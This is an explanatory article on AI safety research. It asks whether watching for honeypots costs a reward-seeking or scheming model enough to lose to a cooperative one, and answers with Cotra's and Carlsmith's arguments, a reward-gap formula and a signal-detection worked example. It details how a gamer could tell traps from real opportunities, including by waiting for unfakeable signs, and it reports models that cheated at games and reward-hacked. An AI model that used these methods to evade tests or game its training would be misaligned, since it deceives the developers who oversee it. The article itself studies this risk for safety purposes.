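# Does watching for hidden tests cost a training gamer enough reward to lose to a cooperative model?

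## Training gamers, honeypots and selection by reward

A training gamer is an AI model that performs well in training because it aims at reward, the score that the training process gives its behaviour. It can be hard to tell apart from a model that does what its developers intend, since honest and useful work usually scores well. The two behave differently when misconduct would score better and go unnoticed. Developers can stage fake opportunities of this kind, called honeypots, and penalise any model that takes them. Researchers disagree about whether this only teaches gamers to be careful or makes gaming lose more reward than it gains.

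### How reward changes a model

Modern AI models are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers usually first train a network to predict text, which gives it broad knowledge of the world, and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt. The score may come from a human rater, an automatic check such as whether a program runs, or a second model that imitates human judgement. An algorithm called gradient descent then makes small changes to the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Over many attempts, these changes strengthen whatever computation led to higher scores.

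Researchers describe this as selection, and they call a model's overall way of behaving across situations its policy. Selection here usually means that training gradually reshapes a single model so that one policy replaces another, though the word can also suggest a contest between finished models in which developers throw out the losers.

Gradient descent uses only the scores, so if a rater gives a high score to a confident wrong answer, the weights shift towards producing confident wrong answers. A high score also doesn't determine which outcomes the model's computation ends up steering towards. In *Scheming AIs*, a study of whether models will feign good conduct to gain power, Carlsmith (2023) points out that reinforcement learning makes rewarded actions more likely but leaves open which internal objectives, if any, produce them. The candidates in *AI Goals Forecast*, part of AI 2027's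 scenario of near-future AI development, include high scores themselves, things that only correlated with high scores in training, and widely useful things such as knowledge, power and resources.

### Gamers and cooperative models

The phrase "playing the training game" comes from Ajeya Cotra, who in 2022 imagined a company, Magma, training a model, Alex, to do everything a human scientist could do from a desk with a computer. Much of Alex's reward comes from human judgements of its work. Cotra assumes that Alex acquires situational awareness, meaning that it knows it is a model in training and understands the people who grade it. She compares Alex to a literature student who knows how a professor's politics affect the marks.

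Alex then makes its behaviour look as good as possible to its graders, and knowingly disregards their intentions when following them would get less reward. In one of Cotra's examples, the Catholic Church of the 1400s trains Alex. If asked how the solar system works, Alex would get more reward for repeating Church doctrine than for telling the truth.

Cotra's claim is about behaviour, and models with different motives could behave this way. Carlsmith distinguishes these motives, and defines a training gamer as a model that understands the process that trains it and aims at some part of the process that assigns reward, such as the data collected about its behaviour, the rater's verdict or the number stored at the end. He compares it to an engineer at a widget company who works for good performance reviews, regardless of how this affects the widgets.

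A terminal gamer wants reward for its own sake. An instrumental gamer wants reward as a means to something else, as most employees want good reviews because they can lead to a raise. The usual worry is that a model wants reward as a means to power, though its aim could in principle be harmless. Carlsmith imagines a model that seeks reward because it wants its designers to get raises. A model may have goals that reach beyond the current episode, which is roughly the period whose consequences training pushes it to care about. If it expects low reward to lead to changes in those goals, it has a reason to score well now, so that it can keep them and pursue them once it has more freedom. Carlsmith calls a model that games training to gain power a schemer, and schemers are the instrumental gamers at issue in the dispute over honeypots. In 2023 he estimated a chance of about 25% that using standard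 methods to train a goal-directed, situationally aware model somewhat above human level would produce a schemer.

These types are not perfectly distinct. A model might want reward itself, but for every model that shares its weights and not only for its own current episode. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* calls this beyond-episode reward-seeking. Under Carlsmith's definitions, such a model is not a terminal gamer, and it becomes a schemer if wanting reward beyond the episode leads it to game training for the sake of later power. Real models may also have mixed motives.

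More recent work has widened the category. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, argues that anyone who finds reward-seekers plausible should also take seriously a family of neighbouring motives that centre on doing well under selection. Redwood's companion piece, *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, describes the misbehaviour of current models as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly like the product of such motives, so the case for a terminal gamer no longer rests on thought experiments alone. It also rates fitness-seekers as safer in many ways than classic schemers.

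A cooperative model does what its developers intend, whether or not anyone is watching. The nearest type in Carlsmith's scheme is the "training saint", which directly pursues what training rewards. If developers reward a model for collecting gold coins, a training saint's goal is to collect gold coins. It resembles an engineer who tries to build the widget the company asked for and gets good reviews as a result.

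A saint and a cooperative model behave differently when developers reward the wrong thing. Suppose raters consistently prefer flattery to candour. A saint that has taken flattery as its goal will flatter and score well without thinking about the scoring process, while a cooperative model will stay candid and lose reward. Any comparison between gaming and cooperation therefore depends on how closely the reward matches what the developers intended. If the match is perfect, cooperation earns everything that honest work can earn. A poor match puts the cooperative model at a disadvantage from the start, and it can score lower than saints as well as gamers.

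Carlsmith's scheme also includes a kind of model that pursues something that happened to accompany the intended goal in training, rather than that goal or reward. For example, a model trained to collect gold coins, in environments where nothing else was gold, may have learned to want gold in general. It scores as well as the saint until it encounters other gold objects, such as gold cupcakes. A model like this can do well in training without gaming it, so good scores and imperfect goals are not enough to identify a gamer.

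### Honeypots, real opportunities and vigilance

A honeypot is a staged chance to misbehave, which developers build to look real and penalise a model for taking. In an example from Cotra, Magma's researchers deliberately put a security hole in the website where Alex's raters enter their scores. Alex comes across the hole partway through a task and could insert code to set all its scores to the maximum. The researchers give Alex a large negative reward if it uses the hole, and a positive reward if it leaves the hole alone or checks with a human.

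Carlsmith calls honeypots "traps" and contrasts them with honest tests, in which developers truthfully offer a model a situation where acting on its real aims is its best option. For example, they might show it good evidence that dishonest answers will earn reward in this episode, and see whether it answers dishonestly. A honeypot relies on deception, so it stops working on a gamer that can recognise it.

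If the hole is instead an ordinary programming mistake, nobody is watching it, and the altered scores will go straight into training. This is a real opportunity, a situation in training where misconduct would earn more reward than honest work and go unpunished. Real opportunities can also be much less dramatic. A model can tell a rater what the rater hopes to hear, or play down a flaw in its work, and Cotra thinks almost every complex task offers some small gain of this kind. Whether she is right matters because a gamer that finds little to exploit gains little to offset the reward it loses by looking.

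A gamer that finds the hole has to estimate the chance that it is real rather than a honeypot. Suppose a successful edit earns one point more than honest work, and falling for a honeypot earns nine points less. Using the hole then raises the average reward only if the chance that it is real exceeds 90%, because at exactly 90%, nine gains of one point would cancel one loss of nine. The gamer's estimate might depend on whether the hole is suspiciously convenient, whether the surrounding files look like those of a working system, and whether the developers could have known of the flaw.

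Vigilance is the work of judging whether an apparent opportunity is real or a honeypot. Carlsmith compares a schemer to a would-be thief in a surveillance state, where the police constantly set traps and control much of what the thief can learn. A cooperative model doesn't need to judge whether an opportunity is real, because it wouldn't exploit it either way.

Caution means behaving well unless nearly certain that an opportunity to cheat is real. Vigilance is the thinking a gamer does to judge whether the opportunity is real, and even a cautious gamer must do some of this thinking to ever take a real one. The vigilance cost is the average reward a gamer loses by using computation for this thinking instead of the task. It can be zero if the model has enough time to examine the opportunity and still do the task just as well. Under a tight limit on time or computation, the same examination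 could leave a bug unfixed or a proof unfinished.

### Earning reward, winning selection and staying safe

Discussions of honeypots often run three questions together: which policy earns more reward, which policy training finds, and which policy is safe after training.

The reward gap is the gamer's average training reward minus the cooperative policy's. It rises when the gamer exploits real opportunities, and falls with honeypot penalties and the reward the gamer loses by watching for hidden tests. For the same two policies, the gap can be positive in one training environment and negative in another, because environments differ in how many opportunities they contain and how well developers police them.

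A positive gap favours the gamer but does not guarantee that training will produce a gamer. Gradient descent moves in small steps from wherever the model currently is, and Carlsmith doubts that every path towards scheming offers higher reward at each step. Training also has slack, meaning that it tolerates small shortfalls in reward. When policies score equally, the outcome depends on the learning process's other tendencies, called inductive biases. Carlsmith compares this to predicting which house a buyer will choose when price matters most but some poorly understood tastes also play a part. Price is the best guide when prices differ, but if two houses cost the same, the prediction depends on those tastes.

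The principle behind *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* is that we should expect motives that lead to behaviour which causes those same motives to be selected. Gaming and cooperation are both serious candidates, since each can produce behaviour that earns high reward. If they earn nearly the same reward, the principle doesn't determine which one will be selected.

Safety after training is a separate question. In a toy example from Evan Hubinger and colleagues, which Carlsmith reproduces, developers train a robot to go to location A, but in the long run it wants to reach location B. It goes to A during training so that the developers will not alter its goal, then goes to B once training stops. Its training record is identical to that of a robot that wanted A all along. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* raises the same concern that very similar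 or even identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on the motive behind it. A developer who watches a model refuse a thousand honeypots has good evidence about how it treats honeypots, but either a cooperative model or a gamer that recognised all thousand could have produced that record.

The dispute over vigilance is about whether watching for hidden tests reduces a training gamer's reward enough for training to select a cooperative model instead. The answer matters for safety after training, but a dangerous policy can still earn more reward than a safe one.

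One side holds that honeypots can at best make a training gamer's reward equal to a cooperative model's. Cotra argues that a gamer that behaves well whenever it is unsure earns as much as the cooperative policy on honeypots, and more whenever it finds a real opportunity. On this view, better honeypots can shrink the gamer's lead but can't make it fall behind.

The other side holds that if a gamer and a cooperative model would otherwise earn equal reward, vigilance gives the cooperative model the advantage. Carlsmith counts checking for traps among the extra reasoning that a schemer must do and other models need not. The burden of this extra reasoning is known in the scheming literature as a speed cost. If the reasoning takes anything away from the task, a gamer that finds no real opportunities earns slightly less than a model that never looked for them. Where real opportunities exist, the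 gamer earns more only if they add more reward than the search takes away.

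## The argument that a cautious gamer can at worst tie

Cotra argued that a cautious gamer can at worst tie with a cooperative model in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, the 2022 Cold Takes essay that introduced Magma and Alex. In her view, honesty and obedience can match gaming in expected reward only if Magma leaves no situation in training where Alex could realise that dishonesty or manipulation would earn more reward. If a few such situations remain, she argued, Alex does best by playing the training game and watching for them.

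Written out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. In any situation, a gamer can do what the cooperative model would do, and earn the same reward.
2. It can do this whenever it is unsure whether an opportunity to misbehave is real.
3. It departs from cooperative behaviour only where it expects to earn more by doing so.
4. Its average reward is therefore never lower than the cooperative model's.
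5. If training contains even one real opportunity that the gamer recognises and takes, its average reward is higher.

Decision theorists call this relationship weak dominance. One strategy weakly dominates another if it never does worse and sometimes does better. We can derive it here by grouping together all the training situations that look the same to the gamer. Let p(s) be situation s's share of training, and let G(s) and C(s) be the average rewards that the gamer and the cooperative model earn in it. The gamer's overall lead is the sum of p(s) × [G(s) − C(s)] over all situations. The difference G(s) − C(s) is zero where the gamer copies the cooperative model and, if the gamer's expectations are right, positive where it departs. The overall lead therefore can't be negative, and one positive term is enough to make it positive.

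The gamer can still lose on a single attempt. In the earlier security-hole example, a successful edit earns one point more than honest work, and falling for a honeypot earns nine points less. If 95% of the holes that look like this one are real, using them gains half a point on average (0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5). But the gamer takes the penalty one time in twenty and loses to the cooperative model on that task.

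Honeypots that Alex leaves alone don't change how its reward compares with the cooperative model's, even if Magma adds a thousand of them. They have more effect by making real opportunities look suspicious, so that Alex copies the cooperative model where it could have gained by gaming. At the extreme, Alex copies it everywhere and the two earn the same reward. Cotra points out that honesty still wouldn't earn more, so it would be unclear which strategy Alex would develop. She suspects it would be gaming, but doesn't defend that view in the essay.

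### How often misconduct pays

In theory, a single real opportunity is enough for the gamer to earn more reward than the cooperative model, but one opportunity in a million tasks would give it only a tiny lead. Cotra expects many more than that, mostly because people make systematic mistakes when they judge work. She compares Alex to a barista who acts more charming to get tips. Alex could seem kinder, harder-working or more deserving of sympathy than it is, whether or not it would act that way once the graders no longer controlled its reward.

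Alex could also improve its results by causing harm that graders underrate. Cotra's examples include the long-term damage from quick fixes, small risks of disaster, and pollution that affects many people slightly. Alex might make Magma's supply chain more efficient from day to day while leaving it more exposed to a rare but very costly shortage. A grader who looks at the daily figures would reward this.

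Better graders would help only up to a point. Cotra imagines sixth-graders judging how honestly Alex deals with third-graders, ninth-graders judging how it deals with sixth-graders, and so on, in the hope that Alex learns always to expect a better-informed judge. But Magma eventually runs out of better judges, and Alex would know this. It could behave as though the best-informed people Magma could plausibly hire were always watching, and still mislead them about whatever they get wrong.

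Cotra is less sure that Alex would attempt blatant misconduct, such as editing the record of its actions or bribing an employee to change its scores. Good security could make opportunities for this rare, and ordinary manipulation might take less time or computation. But if Alex tried it and succeeded, the reward would strengthen whatever had led it to try.

A gamer that mostly uses subtle manipulation, such as flattery, also has less need to investigate each opportunity than one that mostly hacks. A developer can plant a security hole and penalise its use, but can't reliably penalise flattery that graders fail to notice. Cotra thinks Alex could be fairly confident that flattery works on almost everyone.

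Real opportunities also exist in automatically graded work. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that as developers use more reinforcement learning on complex tasks such as software development, they have begun to encounter reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to get a high score. This supports Cotra's premise that such opportunities exist, but doesn't show how many a gamer could find and use without being penalised.

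### What honeypots change

Cotra calls training with honeypots "adversarial training". Developers can write the honeypots by hand or have other models search for them. In Cold Takes' *Appendices* to the essay, she accepts that such training would probably make Alex more cautious. Alex would not always be able to tell honeypots from real opportunities, so it would pass up some fraud, theft and hacking that it could have got away with.

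She doesn't expect the penalties to remove Alex's motive to misbehave. Alex avoids honeypots because it has learned that taking one is likely to score badly, and by the same reasoning it would misbehave when it was confident there was no trap.

Cotra expects the same result if Magma discovers misconduct later and changes its reward to a large negative number. Alex would learn to avoid misconduct that people might plausibly uncover, and to aim for the highest final score after all revisions.

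More varied training would also make Alex less certain about who was judging it and how, so it might manipulate people less. But it could still pick up cues about the likely grader and about whether a task was a trick. Cotra thinks variety could even make things worse. A fixed habit of being helpful and honest might always score best on a narrow set of tasks, but when tasks keep changing, a model probably does better by working out each time how to get the most reward.

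Whether penalties leave the motive in place is harder to establish. A penalty for using a security hole could teach a model to choose its opportunities more carefully, or it could weaken its tendency to look for them at all. Either change would stop it from using that hole. Cotra expects penalties to produce the more careful gamer because it would earn more reward than a model that never takes such chances. Her reply on honeypots therefore relies on the dominance argument and can't independently support it.

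### Opportunities that developers could not fake

The more a gamer knows beyond what its developers know, the more easily it can rule out a trap. Cotra imagines that Alex finds a zero-day exploit, a security flaw unknown to the software's makers. Alex can recognise the flaw only because it has learned things about computer hardware that it is fairly confident no Magma engineer knows. Magma's engineers could not have planted a flaw they don't understand, so Alex could use it to edit its reward with little fear that it was a trap.

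Cotra compares this knowledge to what AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, has learned about the game that no human knows. Alex should find more opportunities of this kind as it does more research. To remove them, people would have to keep up with everything Alex learns or read its intentions from its internal workings. In 2022 she described research on reading intentions this way as early-stage.

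A flaw that nobody could have planted may still leave evidence when a model uses it. If the reward in the training data no longer matches the score a rater entered, an engineer can notice the difference without understanding how the model caused it. Alex would therefore have to judge the chance of later discovery as well as the chance of a trap. Developers might also use a second model with similar knowledge to build the traps. Cotra acknowledges that models almost as intelligent as Alex might help to supervise it, but thinks turning this into a workable plan would be far from straightforward.

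Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, suggested a different kind of evidence, which Cotra reports in a footnote. A model could test whether a chance to take over from humans is genuine by waiting until someone factors an extremely large number, which means finding the smaller numbers that multiply together to give it. For a large enough number, this takes more computation than developers could use on a training example. Someone will probably manage it eventually, however, so the model could treat the event as a sign that it is no longer in a staged scenario. The developers must not already know the number's factors, because otherwise they could multiply two large primes themselves and pretend to have discovered them.

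The two examples support different conclusions. Alex could raise its reward during training if it finds an exploit there. In Christiano's example, the sign is too hard to produce in training, so watching for it earns no reward there, though it helps a schemer that is prepared to wait. His example is therefore a reason to doubt a model's safety after training, but it has no bearing on whether the gamer or the cooperative model scores higher.

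### When the tie becomes a loss

The gamer is guaranteed not to lose only if it can copy the cooperative model perfectly, is equally good at the task, has well-calibrated confidence, and can judge opportunities to game without losing reward. Some failures of these conditions only reduce its advantage, while others can leave it with less reward than the cooperative model.

Copying the cooperative model is probably the easiest condition to meet, since a model that can write a convincing false report of its work can usually write an accurate one too. Copying is harder when instructions are ambiguous, because the gamer then has to work out what a model that cared about the developers' intentions would do. An imperfect copy loses reward only if the graders mark it down, but then the gamer earns less than the cooperative model even on tasks that offer no opportunity to cheat.

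Calibration is more demanding. A gamer is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that when it is 95% sure that opportunities are real, about 95% of them are. Suppose it is 95% sure that each of the security holes above is real, but only 85% are. Using them then loses half a point on average (0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 9 = −0.5), so a cooperative model that leaves them alone scores higher. If the gamer instead thinks 85% are real when 95% are, it leaves them alone. It misses a gain but still ties, so only overconfidence can put a gamer behind in this example.

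A gamer can also recognise a test but misjudge what it rewards. OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about grading or oversight outside the story of the task, and points out that this reasoning can be wrong. In its example, a model receives dangerous instructions in a test where it is meant to refuse. The model correctly infers that the test is about its alignment, but wrongly concludes that the test rewards following instructions. If the model complies, it loses reward that a cooperative model would have earned by refusing.

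*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes reasoning that strays further, in which a model considers what people would want it to think they want, and notes that such reasoning "permits nearly any interpretation". That makes it hard for researchers to know what the model believes, and gives some reason to doubt that its confidence is justified. But this doesn't establish how often the model misjudges a test, which a comparison of rewards would require.

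*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests that training might remove schemers that struggle to tell honeypots from real opportunities. It also raises the milder failure of missing an opportunity, since many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without ever trying some reward hacks that would have increased their reward. A gamer that never discovers a hack gains nothing from it, but missing it doesn't put the gamer behind a cooperative model.

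The assumption of equal skill may also fail, because training has to produce a competent gamer from a model that isn't one yet. Gradient descent moves in small steps, so a model that manipulates people well may have to develop from one that does it badly. With honeypots and occasional expert graders, the bad manipulator could earn less reward than a model that never tries to manipulate. Training might then move away from manipulation before the model became good at it, even if a skilled manipulator would have earned the most reward.

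A cautious gamer might avoid this stage. It could learn about human psychology from honest work, such as correcting people's misunderstandings of science, and hold off on deception until it was likely to succeed. Cotra also thinks that Alex may know a lot about reward and its own situation before reinforcement learning begins, because its earlier training includes many papers on the subject. *Physics of RL*, a toy model of how reward-seeking emerges, suggests another possible route based on learnability, which is how quickly a motive's results improve with training. Reasoning about reward could start out ineffective but improve with training if it leads a model to try better strategies and apply what it learns on one task to others. Neither route is certain, and a gamer that holds back also has to judge its own ability accurately.

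The derivation leaves out any reward the gamer loses by watching for hidden tests. It treats the two models' rewards as equal whenever they end up doing the same thing, even if the gamer first spent time examining a security hole. If that time reduces its reward, the gamer does slightly worse instead of tying, so Carlsmith's speed argument applies even when the gamer never falls for a honeypot.

A gamer can lose more reward by looking for opportunities than it gains from the ones it finds. Suppose that it looks in a thousand tasks, loses 0.002 points on each by doing so, and finds one opportunity worth a point. It loses two points in total and gains one, so it finishes a point behind. It could avoid the loss by never looking, but then it would find only the opportunities that needed no search. If looking reduces reward in this way, the gamer can guarantee a tie only by giving up the search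 that might have put it ahead.

Part of this work may take no extra effort. In the talk *“Situational Awareness” Makes Measuring Safety Tricky*, Cotra argued that training already encourages models to understand their own circumstances and how people interact with them, because this makes them more useful and helps them predict what they will see. A gamer could use the same knowledge to recognise a honeypot, though it would still have to apply that knowledge to the case in front of it.

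### Whether training favours honesty anyway

Even if gaming earns more, gradient descent might favour honest models for some other reason. Cotra considers several arguments for this and finds none convincing. She thinks it would be risky to bet that deep learning is powerful enough to produce a model that transforms the world, yet weak enough to settle on good behaviour that predictably earns less.

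One of these arguments is that early lessons might last. While Alex is still clumsy, Magma catches and penalises its attempts to cheat, so Alex develops an aversion to clever hacks. That aversion might persist, just as most children who learn not to steal grow into adults who don't steal even when they could get away with it. Cotra replies that Alex could just as easily pick up other attitudes that went along with early success, such as curiosity. She also doubts that an aversion to hacks would survive consistent and significant rewards for deception. The comparison with a child may also be misleading because Alex knows so much before reinforcement learning starts.

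Other researchers are encouraged that gradient descent has often worked better than theory suggested. For example, very large networks often do well on new examples, though they might have been expected to memorise their training data and do badly. Cotra agrees that gradient descent has been surprisingly good at producing models that score highly, including in new situations. This doesn't reassure her, because she worries about cases where a model scores highly by doing something other than what people want.

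Cotra describes evidence that would shift her view. Researchers would first show that a model has some ability, such as recognising the colour red. They would then choose a training procedure that rewards using it, for instance by rewarding the model whenever it approaches a red object. Next they would predict a specific different behaviour, such as approaching purple objects instead, because it is more natural for gradient descent to produce. If many such predictions came true across different fields, she would take more seriously the idea that training might produce honesty instead of gaming.

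The argument closest to the dispute over vigilance is that honesty is more natural than lying. An honest model can state what it believes, while a deceptive one has to keep track of both its beliefs and the different story it tells. People find elaborate lies tiring and often end up deceiving themselves as well. Cotra doubts that human experience is much evidence about Alex, because people's difficulty with lying comes from their particular evolutionary history. She grants that Alex might find lying difficult too, especially since Magma would be trying to encourage honesty.

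She also concedes that if always being honest earned almost as much reward as gaming, it is "possible (though far from certain)" that training would favor honesty because it is more natural. But she expects honesty to earn significantly less, because people have large blind spots when they give rewards. She argues that most people are rarely in situations where lying would benefit them greatly, and that when they are, they often lie despite the difficulty, as undercover agents do when their lives depend on it.

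Her answer therefore depends on how much a gamer can gain from its graders' mistakes, which should vary from task to task. Cotra thinks that asking Alex to justify its work would probably succeed in mathematics and physics, where a proof or demonstration can settle a question easily. In policy or economics, graders have to weigh less conclusive evidence and are easier to mislead, so her case for a large gap is strongest there. It is weaker where a reliable checker accepts only valid proofs, because a gamer gains little from deception there and a small advantage for honesty could matter more.

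## What caution gives up, and compared with whom

A gamer that behaves well whenever it is unsure will miss some real opportunities to game. Whether these missed opportunities count as a disadvantage of gaming, along with the reward lost to vigilance, depends on which other policy the gamer is competing against.

Suppose a model works through 10,000 training tasks, and honest work earns one point on each. A hundred of the tasks also contain a real opportunity worth an extra half point. A cooperative model takes none of these opportunities. A cautious gamer recognises and takes 20 of them, so it finishes 10 points ahead of the cooperative model. A bolder gamer takes all hundred and finishes 50 points ahead. Caution therefore leaves the gamer 40 points behind its bolder rival but still ahead of the cooperative model.

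Training might replace the cautious gamer with the bolder one, but that wouldn't help the cooperative model. Missed opportunities help the cooperative model only because they shrink the gamer's lead, which makes it easier for the reward lost to vigilance to erase it. If watching for honeypots lowers a gamer's reward by 20 points over the 10,000 tasks, a gamer that would otherwise lead by 50 points stays ahead, and one that would lead by 10 falls behind.

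A schemer may also pass up chances at power, such as a chance to copy its weights to a computer outside the developers' control. This could set back its plans, but it doesn't lower its training score, because graders score its work on the task. Taking a chance at power that developers staged as a test can lower the score. In the Cold Takes appendices, Cotra suggests that developers could fool a model into thinking that an AI takeover is possible and select against models that attempt one.

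Long-term aims can also make a schemer forgo reward. Cotra thinks a terminal gamer might risk a blatant hack for the immediate reward, while a model with longer-term goals might hold back because discovery could lead to retraining. The schemer would then earn less than the terminal gamer, but no less than a cooperative model that never hacks.

### The reward gap as a formula

If the gamer and the cooperative model are equally good at honest work, the average reward gap per episode, Δ, is:

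Δ = r·g·H − h·L·F − c − o

An episode here is one attempt at a training task, and the symbols have these meanings:

- r is the share of episodes that contain a real opportunity.
- g is the extra reward, compared with honest work, from taking a real opportunity.
- H is the share of real opportunities that the gamer takes.
- h is the share of episodes that contain a honeypot.
- L is the reward lost, compared with honest work, by taking a honeypot.
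- F is the share of honeypots that the gamer takes.
- c is the vigilance cost, averaged over all episodes.
- o is the average reward that the gamer loses through needless caution on ordinary tasks.

Every term in the formula measures a difference from the cooperative model, which takes neither real opportunities nor honeypots. A missed opportunity therefore reduces the gamer's gain by lowering H, but adds no separate penalty.

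If training contains no real opportunities, r is zero and the first term disappears. The other terms can only reduce the gap or leave it unchanged, so it can't be positive. The gamer ties if it takes no honeypots and loses no reward to vigilance or needless caution. Cotra describes this tie, but the gamer loses if either c or o is positive.

Because c is the average reward per task that a gamer loses to vigilance, quite different habits can give the same value. A gamer that loses 0.001 points on every task has the same c as one that loses 0.05 points only on the 2% of tasks where something looks like an opportunity. The second gamer must be able to notice a likely opportunity without first searching for it.

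Needless caution is easy to overlook because it arises on tasks with neither a real opportunity nor a honeypot. An example from *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cheating by AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks), shows how it could happen. An agent that receives an ordinary request for a proof is allowed to consult an existing proof in its workspace, but opening the same file is cheating in an interview that tests the agent's own ability. A gamer that mistakes the ordinary request for a test might leave the file closed and fail to finish the proof. A cooperative model can misread a request too, so o includes only the gamer's additional loss.

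Graders sometimes reward apparent caution. Phan and colleagues report that Anthropic rolled back a training run after agents learned, among other things, to game a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. The reward for those disclaimers belongs in the first term of the formula, because the agents had found a real opportunity in the grading.

There are also different kinds of opportunities, and a fuller formula would add up the first two terms separately for each kind. For example, if flattery added 0.01 points on 30% of tasks, it would raise the gap by 0.003 points, no matter how realistic the developers' honeypots were.

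### Telling real opportunities from honeypots

A gamer that acts on weaker evidence takes more real opportunities but also falls for more honeypots, so H and F rise together. Signal detection theory, a model from the study of perception, describes this trade-off. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) illustrates it with a person who sees someone scowling and must judge whether they are angry. Angry faces are the targets, and faces that only look angry are the foils.

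For a gamer, real opportunities are targets and honeypots are foils. Acting on a target is a correct detection and earns g more than honest work, while acting on a foil is a false alarm and earns L less than honest work. When the gamer misses a target or correctly rejects a foil, it works honestly and earns the same as the cooperative model.

The standard version of the theory combines all the evidence about an opportunity into one number, x. The higher x is, the more likely the opportunity is to be real. Among honeypots, x follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Among real opportunities, the curve has the same width but is centred at d′. When d′ is larger, the curves overlap less, so real and staged opportunities are easier to tell apart. If half the opportunities were real, a gamer that tried only to label them correctly would be right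 about 60% of the time at a d′ of 0.5, 69% at 1, 84% at 2 and 93% at 3.

In *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024) distinguish this sensitivity from the threshold for acting. Sensitivity depends on the observer's abilities and the quality of the evidence, while the observer largely chooses the threshold. A gamer can become more cautious by raising its threshold without getting better at recognising honeypots.

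Suppose that the gamer acts whenever x is above a threshold t. At the best threshold, the average gain from acting on evidence of exactly that strength equals the average loss:

r·g × (height of the real curve at t) = h·L × (height of the honeypot curve at t)

For these two curves, the height of the real curve divided by the height of the honeypot curve is e raised to the power d′t − d′²/2. Setting this ratio equal to hL/rg and taking logarithms gives:

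t = d′/2 + ln(hL/rg)/d′

More honeypots or heavier penalties raise the threshold t, and more frequent or more valuable real opportunities lower it. Maniscalco and colleagues give the same rule for any choice between two categories with unequal payoffs, but they measure the threshold from the midpoint between the curves, so their formula has no d′/2 term. The threshold determines H, the share of the real curve above t, and F, the share of the honeypot curve above t.

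### A worked example

Suppose an ordinary success earns 1 point, and real opportunities and honeypots each appear in 1% of episodes. Taking a real opportunity gains 0.5 points, and taking a honeypot loses 2. These values are illustrative and don't come from any training run.

With these values, hL/rg is 0.02/0.005, or 4. Real opportunities and honeypots are equally common, so the gamer should act only when the evidence makes a real opportunity at least four times as likely as a honeypot. That means being at least 80% sure. At a d′ of 1, the best threshold is 1.89. The gamer then takes about 18.8% of real opportunities and 2.96% of honeypots, and its average gain before vigilance costs is:

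0.01 × 0.5 × 0.188 − 0.01 × 2 × 0.0296 ≈ 0.00035

The table gives the results for four values of d′. The last column subtracts a vigilance cost of 0.001 and assumes no needless caution.

| d′ | Best threshold | Real opportunities taken | Honeypots taken | Gain before vigilance cost | Gap when c = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.02 | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.000004 | −0.0010 |
| 1 | 1.89 | 19% | 3.0% | 0.00035 | −0.00065 |
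| 2 | 1.69 | 62% | 4.5% | 0.0022 | 0.0012 |
| 3 | 1.96 | 85% | 2.5% | 0.0038 | 0.0028 |

A gamer that could recognise every honeypot would gain 0.005 points per episode. If vigilance lowers its reward by 0.001, a thousandth of an ordinary success, the gamer falls behind the cooperative model at a detection sensitivity (d′) of 1, breaks even at about 1.4, and is ahead at 2.

At a d′ of 1, the gamer passes up about four in five real opportunities, but a less cautious threshold would leave it worse off. If it acted whenever x was past the midpoint between the curves, it would take 69% of real opportunities but also 31% of honeypots. It would then lose about 0.0027 points per episode, even before counting the reward lost to vigilance.

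Developers could change the result, for example by making honeypots more realistic, which lowers d′. Lowering d′ from 2 to 1 cuts the gain to less than a sixth of what it was.

Fewer grading errors lower r. If d′ stays at 2 and real opportunities become half as common, the gain falls from 0.0022 to about 0.0008, which no longer makes up for the reward lost to vigilance. Each apparent opportunity is then more likely to be a honeypot, so the gamer takes only 48% of the real ones instead of 62%. Doubling the number of honeypots makes the gamer equally suspicious but leaves all the real opportunities in place, so the gain falls only to 0.0016. With a tenth as many real opportunities, the gain is about 0.00006, or one-fortieth of the original.

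The gamer can respond by examining opportunities more closely, which may raise d′ but also adds to c. In this example, raising d′ from 1 to 2 gains about 0.0019 points per episode, so the extra work is worthwhile only if it loses fewer points than that.

Using a single d′ also ignores differences between opportunities. The hardware flaw that Cotra's engineers could not have planted would have a very high d′. If one episode in 500 offered an opportunity like that, worth half a point, the average gain would offset the 0.001 of reward lost to vigilance, even if the gamer took no other opportunities.

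### Whether models weigh costs and benefits

The calculation assumes a gamer that cheats more readily when cheating earns more reward relative to the alternatives. Researchers tested whether GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro behave this way by having them play tic-tac-toe on a six-by-six board, where four in a row wins, against a program that played perfectly. The models earned 10 points for a win and lost 1 for a draw or a loss.

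Each model first read the game's code, which could reveal ways to cheat, and played a practice game that it would normally lose. In the official game, it could tamper with the program or buy a hint that gave the best next move. The researchers varied the price of a hint, ran 20 games at each price, and recorded whether the model first bought a hint or tried to cheat. They also ran a similar test with chess.

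In both games, all three models bought fewer hints and cheated more as the price of a hint rose, and both trends were roughly linear. GPT-5 was the most likely to buy hints and Gemini 3 Pro the most likely to cheat. When a hint was priced at 11 points, winning with one scored −1, the same as losing, and these three models almost never bought one. Three weaker models, o3-mini and two sizes of GPT-OSS, often still did.

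This is good evidence that the stronger models responded to how many points they would lose by being honest. But cheating lost no points, so a model that cared only about points would have cheated however small that loss was. Something else weighed against cheating, perhaps a reluctance to break the rules or an expectation of being penalised. The researchers didn't vary the chance of a honeypot, so the experiment can't show how these models would set a threshold for treating an opportunity as real.

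Some of o3's behaviour is also hard to explain as a calculation. The researchers reran games from just before and just after o3 tried to read the opponent's code. In these games, o3 was more likely to cheat after the attempt, even though it had returned only an error with no useful information. GPT-5 showed no such pattern.

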